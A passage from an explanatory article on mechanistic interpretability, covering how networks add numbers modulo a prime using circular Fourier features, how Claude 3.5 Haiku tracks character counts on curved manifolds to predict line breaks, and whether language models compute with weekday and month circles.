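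Attention does some of the multiplying. A head outputs a weighted average of the vectors for a and b, and the weights vary with cos(wa) − cos(wb). Multiplying the weights by the vectors produces terms such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). Only two of the four heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two only strengthen the embeddings, so the products at the remaining three frequencies must come from the neurons.

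Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network's activity to test whether the regular patterns in the weights were a by-product. The full network had a loss (the error that training minimises) of 0.00000024 on unseen pairs. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss. Removing those ten directions and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss, but removing any other frequency did not. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each and responded in the same way.

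These results are much stronger than finding a circle in a plot because they show that the network depends on these directions and needs almost nothing else for this task.

### Why the network uses several circles

With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. The table shows how adding frequencies widens this gap in the twelve-number case. Each row gives the score of a candidate answer at a given distance from the right one.

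| Steps from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |
| k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.87 | −1 |
| k = 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Every wave peaks at the right answer, but their other high points fall in different places and cancel when the waves are added. With 113 numbers, some wrong answers score even closer to the right one on a single wave. At frequency 14, a candidate eight away from the right answer scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost exactly one full turn. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.99. Summed over all five frequencies with equal weights, it scores about 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

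*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a sum modulo 12 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2, 6 or 10, so it is 2. No exact lists like these exist for sums modulo 113, because 113 is prime, but each frequency provides an approximate one. Frequencies 14 and 35 both favour the right answer, but frequency 14 also favours the numbers 8 and 16 away from it, while frequency 35 favours those 42 and 29 away.

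They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by a tenth of the right answer's score. Squaring the modulus raises the number of frequencies from four to eight. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew logarithmically, which fits the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found for 113.

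### The clock and the pizza

Networks that place numbers on circles can use different algorithms to add them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure that uses the angle-addition identities the clock, and describe another that they call the pizza. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, so that its heads could not multiply. Both learned to add modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles.

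The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. For 8 and 6 on the twelve-number circle, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°, half the 420° sum of the two points' angles. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have averages on the same line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, as in a pizza.

To find the answer, the network has to double the angle of the average. It can approximate this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version of this calculation for both coordinates. For 8 + 6, it produces the point (0.32, 0.61), which lies at 63°, and the nearest candidate is 2, at 60°.

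The resulting score for candidate c is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the length of the averaged vector, which shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle and is zero when they are opposite. Both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 average to the centre, so this circle can't be used to distinguish them, although the answers are 8 and 10.

One test for telling the algorithms apart uses this weakness by measuring how much the right answer's logit depends on a − b. On a scale from 0 (it depends only on the difference) to 1 (it doesn't depend on the difference), the constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Another test changes the embedding of a or b slightly and compares the effects on a logit. The effects should be the same in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings, whereas in the clock algorithm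 the effect of changing a depends on b. The measured similarity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one.

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to a single circle, the constant-attention network got only 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

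Gradually turning on attention shifted the trained networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention to make the shift. Some networks fell in between. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks run both algorithms in parallel, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas, but they did not reverse-engineer one to confirm this.

### One algorithm after all?

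McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as two ways of building the same approximate shortlists. They also found that neurons in the first layer after attention mostly receive a simple sum,

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts called phases. The sum contains no product of a and b, which is not what one would expect if attention had already completed the clock's multiplication.

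Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined groups of neurons that share a frequency. They proved that if the phases φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the group form the pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that records the positions of a and b separately. In the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in such a group, and the points formed a disc. A network that received a and b as separate inputs produced the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

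The evidence for a shared disc is good, and it agrees with the earlier finding that only two attention heads multiplied. It is also consistent with what Nanda and colleagues measured after the ReLUs, because a ReLU can create the missing products from a simple sum. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. Small changes to an embedding can move it off the circle, so networks that agree on every real input may still react differently to such changes. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the network of Nanda and colleagues as a clock.

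### Tidy neurons, hidden algorithm

In that network, 433 of the 512 neurons respond mainly to a single frequency. Such neurons look close to monosemantic by the usual standard, and a researcher could label one "frequency 42", but the label doesn't explain how the network adds.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show what the label leaves out. They trained networks with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and the neurons of each frequency had evenly spread phases. Their theory replaces the ReLU with squaring, which makes the calculation short. A neuron with phase φ computes

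[cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ)]² = 2cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [1 + cos(w(a+b)+2φ)]

It then adds this number, multiplied by cos(wc+2φ), to the logit of each candidate c. The doubled phase in the output weights is also what He and colleagues measured. Expanding the product gives

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the signal for the right answer and is the same in every neuron of that frequency. The other two change with φ and are noise. A single neuron can only scale a fixed pattern of output weights, so it gives the highest score to the same candidate whatever the input. With twelve numbers, w = 30° and φ = 0, that candidate is 0. Adding two neurons with phases of 120° and 240° cancels the noise terms exactly, and the three together give the highest score to 2 for the sum 8 + 6.

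The factor in front remains, and it is the square of the factor in the pizza algorithm. When a network combines all frequencies, this factor creates false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the false peaks are at 16 and 12, and the highest peak is still at the correct answer, 14. He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator function".

So someone interpreting neurons one at a time would find the frequencies but miss the addition. Training methods that aim for one meaning per neuron can succeed here and still leave the computation spread across a group of neurons.

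### Why small weights favour circles

A network could also memorise the addition table, so something in training must favour the waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains this preference through the margin. The margin is the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer, measured on the input where that lead is smallest. A network can increase its margin by enlarging its weights, so margins should only be compared between networks with the same total weight.

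Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, squared activations, a prime modulus p and at least 4(p−1) neurons. Total weight is the L₂,₃ norm,

(Σᵢ ‖ωᵢ‖³)^(1/3)

where ωᵢ is the list of all weights into and out of neuron i, and ‖ωᵢ‖ is its ordinary length. With this norm fixed, every network that achieves the largest possible margin has exactly one frequency per neuron, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

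Each neuron uses a single frequency because that is the most efficient use of its weights. A frequency contributes to the average margin through the product of three strengths, those in the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the output. If a neuron divides its squared weight equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 of its former value and each product to 0.35, so the two together contribute 0.71 of what one frequency did. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers, though its proof requires four times as many neurons for each additional number.

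Networks trained with the L₂,₃ penalty came close to the predicted margin, and each neuron used almost only one frequency. The pattern was less exact with ReLUs and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, where the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of a neuron's power. The theorem does not explain why a transformer uses so few circles. At modulus 113, the theorem would require all 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues found five. McCracken and colleagues observed that the number of frequencies drops sharply once a network has trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer.

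Grokking suggests the same kind of pressure. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the circles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution, which needed larger weights. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks never generalised. A pressure towards simplicity can therefore produce circles rather than straight directions, at least when simplicity means small weights. A penalty that targets single meanings might act differently.

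The margin argument describes the best possible solution, but training may not reach it. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay has a nonzero chance of ending up with its power spread equally over all frequencies. In his main example, the neuron stops responding to any input. This is a narrow exception, since one neuron can't solve the task, but it shows that training doesn't always produce single frequencies. In larger networks, He and colleagues find that frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one dominates depends on its strength and phase in the random starting weights.

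*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the waves to the training data. The statistics that drive the main training updates have the symmetry of a cycle, so waves at different frequencies develop almost independently. Karkada and colleagues made the same argument about the months of the year, using word counts from text instead of the addition table.

### Limits of the toy task

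Modular addition is an unusually favourable case to analyse because the symmetry is exact, the network has nothing else to represent, and one algorithm solves the whole task. Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual work, and they note that larger models solve harder problems with many more mechanisms. Their measures of progress during training are also specific to this task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

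Some networks trained on modular addition do not learn circles. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% passed their test for circular embeddings, and with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. The test is strict, so some of the networks that failed may contain less regular circles, but some embeddings looked like lines or Lissajous curves. Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms behind these shapes, so most of what is known about modular addition comes from the networks that were easiest to interpret.

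Some circles are visible only when the numbers are put in the right order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime do so by adding angles. With the numbers in their usual order, these networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. The right order comes from writing each number as a power. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, a few clean frequencies appeared. Number theory supplies this order, but for most concepts in a language model, no theory specifies the order in which to look for a circle.

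## How a language model counts characters on a curved manifold

Character counts are ordered, and they matter in ordinary text. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, which doesn't include the length of each token.

Gurnee and colleagues worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Their main example is a short text wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, but only eight are left, so the correct prediction is a newline, the token that ends a line. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits.

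The text doesn't include its line width. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. Haiku has to estimate the width from earlier lines, subtract the number of characters in the current line, and compare the result with the length of a word it has not yet produced. Gurnee and colleagues found that token lengths, character counts, line widths and remaining characters each lie on a curve in Haiku's activations.

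### A good linear probe and a curved representation

Most of the experiments used a collection of prose, stripped of its original newlines and rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This might suggest that Haiku stores the count along a single direction.

A linear probe measures position along one direction and ignores all the others, so it can read the count perfectly and still miss most of the representation. Suppose the counts lie on one turn of a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase, with a radius of 1 and a height of 1. A probe that points straight up recovers every count, but height accounts for only about 8% of the variance among the points. The other 92% comes from the circle. If later layers use the circle, a researcher who relies only on the probe will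 miss what those layers do.

Haiku's curve resembles this example. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each of the 150 counts. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance. The curve looks like a helix in the first three and twists in a more complicated way in the other three.

The count is also approximate. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 150 counts and took the strongest response as the answer, the typical error was about five characters. An R² of 0.985 implies a similar error, so the curve offers little advantage to someone who only wants to read the count. The curve is useful when the model has to compare the count with another quantity.

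A crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for several layers, gives a second description of the same activations. Ten of its 10 million features respond smoothly to the character count, each over one range of counts. For instance, one responds between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows. For most counts, two features are active together. Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

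### Adding up token lengths

The count starts from the token embeddings, which already contain information about each token's length. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens with the same number of characters, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 formed a rough circle with a ripple. Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a running total. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count four times as much as the neuron layers do, so they analysed only the heads.

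It isn't obvious how an attention head could count, because its output is a weighted average, which doesn't grow with the number of items averaged. Haiku's counting heads get around this by using the newline at the start of the line as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head puts all its attention on that newline. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to some maximum range.

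Tokens average about four characters, so the way a head splits its attention between the newline and recent tokens gives a rough character count. For example, a head might stay on the newline for four tokens and have a range of eight. Early in the line, its output indicates a count of about 4 × 4 = 16. From the twelfth token onwards, the newline is out of range, and the output indicates about 12 × 4 = 48. In between, the output is a mixture of the two. A further correction raises the estimate if the tokens in range are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

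One such head counts only crudely, and its output moves almost along a single ray. But each head's output changes at a different distance from the newline and in its own direction, so their sum follows a bent path as the line gets longer. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six heads from layer 1 raises this to 0.97. The layer 1 heads work similarly but can also use the estimate from layer 0.

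Gurnee and colleagues argue that multiple attention heads have to build the curved manifold together. One head only averages its inputs and applies a linear map to them, so it can't produce much more curvature than they already have. No single component of Haiku therefore contains the character counter.

### Replacing one count with another

A curve in the averages could be a by-product that the model does not use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues first set the leading principal components of the count to zero at one early layer. For comparison, they did the same to a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count components made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline.

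Deleting a subspace can give misleading results, because unrelated features in superposition may share it. Gurnee and colleagues think such sharing is less likely here, since almost every token has a character count and the subspace is in constant use. The damage was largely confined to newlines, which supports their view.

Their second experiment replaced one count with another. In the "aluminum" text, the true count at the last token is 42. They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for some other count c:

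a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here a is the original activation and μ_c is the average over all tokens with count c. They did this at three neighbouring early layers and also adjusted the previous token to keep the two counts consistent. If Haiku uses this representation, it should predict "aluminum" when the substitute count is low and a line break when it is high. Changing only the six leading dimensions was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line.

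This is good evidence that the six-dimensional subspace controls the decision, although it comes from a single prompt. It is weaker evidence that the shape of the curve matters, because swapping averages would also have worked if the 150 counts had been scattered through the subspace in no particular order. The next stage, where Haiku compares two curves, provides better evidence that the shape matters.

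### Rotating one curve against another

Haiku stores the width of each completed line on a separate curve, at the newline that ends the line. To compute how close the current line is to its limit, the model has to compare this width with the current character count, which is stored at a different position. Attention heads can make this comparison. A head maps the activation at the current token to a vector called a query, and the activation at each earlier token to one called a key. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more the head attends to that earlier token.

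Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that attend to the previous newline only when the end of the line is near. In the residual stream, the directions for character counts and line widths are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After one boundary head converts them into queries and keys, the similarity peaks at nearly 1, and the best match for a count is a slightly larger width. In effect, the head rotates one curve along the other. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

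A single circle is enough to show why rotation helps. Suppose each character takes up 2° and the head rotates the count forward by ten characters, or 20°. The dot product for count i and width k is then

cos(2° · (k − i − 10))

This is 1 when exactly ten characters remain, whether the line has 40 of 50 characters or 90 of 100. It falls only to 0.77 when 30 remain, so the peak is broad. The same calculation scores candidate answers in modular addition, where additional frequencies make the peak narrower. The further dimensions of Haiku's curve act like those frequencies.

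If Haiku stored the character count and line width as plain numbers along a straight line, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 would give 2,100 for a width of 50 but 4,200 for a width of 100, where the end of the line of text is much further away. Rescaling or shifting the numbers doesn't make the dot product peak at the right distance. The linear probe alone doesn't reveal this difference.

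One boundary head cannot distinguish every number of remaining characters. The first one that Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most when between 0 and 10 or between 15 and 20 characters are left. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but their sum is a curve along which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two components capture 92% of the sum's variance. Gurnee and colleagues say that after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted that others must exist to produce the curvature.

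The researchers repeated the removal and replacement experiments on this smaller subspace. As before, removing it did the most damage where a newline was due, and replacing the number of characters remaining changed the prediction for "aluminum". For this part of the circuit, the evidence from the weights, the activity of the heads and the interventions is consistent.

### Comparing the remaining space with the next word

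The boundary heads feed features that signal an approaching line end regardless of which word comes next. Whether to break the line depends on both the space remaining and the length of the next word. With eight characters left, "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not, because it needs nine characters including the space before it.

To see how Haiku combines the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the next token, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from about 90% of the way through the model for each value of each quantity, from 1 to 15. The averages for each quantity form a curve. At this stage the two curves are only slightly bent and lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, much like the axes of a graph. If i characters remain and the next token needs j, Haiku should break the line when j is greater than i. The points (i, j) where this is true lie on one side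 of a straight line. When 8 characters remain, "tin" with its space is at (8, 4) and "aluminum" with its space is on the other side at (8, 9), so Haiku should break the line only before "aluminum".

A linear rule can therefore make the decision. Gurnee and colleagues derived a flat boundary from the averages and applied it to real text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. This means the rule ranks a place where a newline belongs above one where it doesn't 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

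The crosscoder features show the same pattern. The feature that most influences the "aluminum" prediction is active only when the next word would be too long for the line. Its two main inputs are a feature for the word "aluminum" and one for the approaching end of the line. Other features suppress the newline when the next word barely fits.

This last stage is the least certain. The evidence for the perpendicular arrangement comes from a classifier rather than an intervention, and Gurnee and colleagues think there must be additional mechanisms for words of several tokens. They also don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. It might use the longest line or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

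Haiku uses strongly curved representations to measure a distance, then converts the result into a largely uncurved form that a linear rule can use. A smaller range of values makes this possible, since 15 values need less curvature than 150 to stay distinct.

### Text that disrupts the count

If the counting heads depend on finding the previous newline, text that draws their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of these heads also respond to "@@". In files that record changes to source code, "@@" marks a place where a reader might want to restart the count.

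Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. They compare this to visual illusions in which extra marks make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

Any odd insertion might have had this effect, so they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. The probability of a newline was 0.79 in the original text. Most pairs lowered it moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs lowered it sharply, and most of those were programming symbols, such as ">>" and "}}". The pairs that disrupted the counting heads most also tended to lower the probability most. "@@" also misled Haiku when it was prompted directly to compare the lengths of two lines, whichever order the options came in.

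These results are persuasive because the researchers predicted the failure from their account of the heads before they observed it. They support the account of how Haiku counts, but they don't test whether the count lies on a curve, since any counter that starts from the newline would have the same weakness. Code symbols might also disrupt line breaks in other ways, for example by making the text look less like prose.

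### Features, geometry and the complexity tax

The ten features and the curve describe the same activations in two ways, which Gurnee and colleagues call a duality. In terms of features, the count is a list of ten feature strengths, most of them zero, and a boundary head is a table of weights that connects count features to width features. In terms of the curve, the count is a position along it, and the boundary head is a rotation. Both descriptions give the same count, apart from a small reconstruction error.

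The descriptions differ in how easy they are to understand. If ten features covered the counts and ten covered the widths, the table for one boundary head would have 100 entries. Even if every entry were correct, a researcher could fail to notice that together they describe one curve sliding along another. An explanation in terms of features may be true but much more complicated than it needs to be, a problem Gurnee and colleagues call the complexity tax.

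The researchers nevertheless needed the features to find the curve. They first tried probes and interventions but made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. They succeeded after drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another in producing one prediction. The graph linked a feature for lines 40 to 60 characters long to a feature for counts between 35 and 50. Several such features were often active at once with different strengths, which suggested that they were parts of something continuous.

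The geometric description has its own drawbacks. It took researchers a lot of time, and it worked because the variable was known and easy to measure. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting "aluminum" in the first place, Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on features. They expect that geometric structures generally can be described both geometrically and in terms of features, but they have shown this in detail only for simple quantities like counts.

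The duality also depends on the dictionary finding a sensible set of pieces, as it did here. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar stretches, although some features split further according to the width of the line. Dictionaries may not agree this well elsewhere. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are sparse stand-ins for a model's neuron layers. In one dictionary of about 65,000 features, only about 13,000 had a close match when they repeated the training from a different random start, and most of those corresponded to single neurons. Where the pieces change from run to run, the underlying shape may be the more stable thing to describe.

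For representations like this one, features seem best suited to finding a mechanism and geometry to explaining it. The geometric description led to the prediction of further boundary heads, and it explains why a one-dimensional count would not have worked. Neither the prediction nor the explanation follows from a list of ten features with their active ranges.

### What open models confirm

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same structure in models anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks. They also trained linear probes for the character count at every layer and examined the average activations at the best layer. The table gives their results, with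 accuracy shown as a range where it applies to a whole model family.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
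| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In the models with a strong signal, the averages form a smooth, ordered curve that resembles a helix. Sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma 2 contain features that peak at particular counts, as in Haiku. But the signal reaches its maximum in later layers than in Haiku, and three components usually capture nearly all the variance, while in Haiku it takes six to capture 95%. Size doesn't explain which models can do the task, since the small Pythia 410M far outperforms the largest GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text explains the difference in performance.

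The table also shows that a linear probe's fit to the character count is a poor guide to how well a model predicts line breaks. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², but one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks as the other. The Gemma 3 family does well on the task, though the best probe on its 4B model explains only half the variance in the count.

Using one line width throughout also makes it impossible to determine from a probe whether a model represents the number of characters used or the number left. When every line is 150 characters wide, a token 100 characters into the line is also about 50 characters from its end. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width. Sinii and Balagansky also describe their probe results as correlational, since they did not test the effect of changing activations.

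Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran that missing test on Llama 3.1 8B. They too found a helix at layer 5, and three components captured 96.8% of the variance among the averages. Removing these components sharply increased the model's errors at every width they tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. So the count subspace plays a causal role in at least one open model.

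They then tested whether a cleaner helix would make Llama better at the task. They added a small set of weights and trained them only to move the layer 5 activations towards an ideal helix, without scoring the model's line breaks. On texts up to 300 characters wide, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6. Both kinds of training used only widths up to 150.

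A further experiment complicates what looks like strong support for the geometric account. Todd and colleagues copied just the three helix coordinates from the trained models into the original one, and the error fell only to 12.9. Much of the benefit came back only when they copied other parts of the activations or copied from later layers. Ordinary training had also barely changed the helix, even though it improved line breaks the most. Llama needs this subspace to break lines, but the trained models must do better because of something other than a tidier helix within it.

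Neither group reports testing open models for the rotation by boundary heads, the perpendicular arrangement of remaining space and word length, or the disruption by "@@". The curve matters most in these later stages, and the evidence for them still comes from one model and one research team. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the mechanism may be unusually clear because line breaking is common in training text and Haiku does it well.

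Related machinery appears to serve other tasks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies "countdown" heads in a model asked to write a sentence with a set number of words and a set final word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, the model almost always writes exactly the right number of words. Todd and colleagues describe the circuitry behind a countdown task of this kind as similar to the helical circuitry for line breaks.

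## Whether language models compute with their weekday and month circles

Language models arrange the months in a circle, and they might work out that February is six months after August by moving around it. A small network trained on modular addition would reach that answer by adding two angles. But word counts alone can produce the circle, so its presence doesn't show that a model uses it. Between 2024 and October 2026, researchers tested whether models use the circle by changing their activations while they answered. They found that the circle matters at some stages of the calculation, but that at least one model does the addition elsewhere.

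### Finding the circles and changing what they hold

Engels and colleagues found the circles without searching specifically for days or months. They used the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, with about 25,000 directions for one layer of GPT-2 small and 65,536 for each of three layers of Mistral 7B. They expected a dictionary to hold many directions in a circle's plane, with neighbouring ones nearly parallel. With only two directions, almost every point would need both, which the penalty on active directions discourages. They therefore grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt each activation from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

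In both models, one group represented the days as a circle in calendar order, and another represented the months the same way. In Mistral, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January. The researchers manually looked through roughly 2,000 of Mistral's 2,700 groups and found no other feature that was both interesting and clearly irreducible.

They then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", pairing every day with every interval from one to seven days, and did the same for months.

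| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the weekday and month circles but can't do either task. Its scores are close to what guessing would give, about 7 correct weekdays and 12 correct months. Llama and Mistral can do both tasks to some extent, but they fail when the same kind of problem is written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers on the month task, 17 were one month too early.

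The main experiment changed the day inside the model without changing the prompt. Engels and colleagues took the five directions of greatest variance at the day's token and fitted a linear probe from them to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α is the number of the day. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the activation's component in the probe's plane to match Thursday's point on the circle. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, because it might also encode the day. Then they ran the remaining layers and compared the logits of the old and new answers.

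In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Thursday, and usually better than copying only the five directions. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. Everything else held only average values, so two numbers were enough to set the day the model started from.

In layer 8 of Mistral, the sparse autoencoder's plane worked nearly as well as the probe's. The new answer led the old one by an average of 2.0 logits with the autoencoder's plane and 2.6 with the probe's. When the researchers reused the two planes in layer 6, the new answer still led by 2.3 logits with the autoencoder's plane but had no lead with the probe's. They also moved the activation off the circle, to distances from the centre ranging from zero to twice the radius. The model's answer followed the angle, which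 suggests that the angle encodes the day.

The circle for the answer was harder to find, because the directions of greatest variance at the last token didn't show it. It appeared in layer 25 of Mistral after the researchers used regression to subtract everything that the starting day and the interval each explained separately. They suggested that the late layers may compute the sum with something like the clock or pizza algorithm found in small modular-addition networks. They didn't test this, but they concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

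### Numbers have circles of their own

Language models also place ordinary numbers on circles. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues in 2024, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark in 2025, found that models represent numbers with Fourier features, pairs of coordinates that hold the sine and cosine of a number for one period. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that these studies found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal notation.

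On the circle with period 10, the number 14 sits at 144 degrees, together with 4, 24 and every other number that ends in 4. On the circle with period 2, it sits with all the even numbers. On the circle with period 100, no other number up to 100 shares its position, but 13 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees away. The long periods distinguish numbers that are far apart and the short ones distinguish neighbours, much as several frequencies did in the toy networks.

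Adding angles also works on these circles. On the circle with period 10, the angles for 8 (August) and 6 add up to a full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 14.

A model could therefore answer the August question in two ways. It could add angles on a circle with period 12 and arrive at February directly, or it could add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answers, but their intermediate results differ. For example, one month after February and seven months after August are both March, so they are the same point on the circle, but the second method first produces 3 for one and 15 for the other.

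### Adding first and converting to a month afterwards

Feucht and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama model in the earlier experiments. They asked it questions about months, weekdays and hours, with intervals of up to two full cycles, and also gave it plain sums such as "6 + 8 =".

Llama's mistakes were a first clue that it may not add months by rotating around a circle, since rotation should work equally well when the count passes December. Llama was right every time when the answer came before the end of the year, as in three months after June, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the count had to pass December. Passing the end of the cycle also lowered accuracy from 95% to 65% for weekdays and from 100% to 61% for hours. These questions tend to have longer intervals, which may account for part of the gap.

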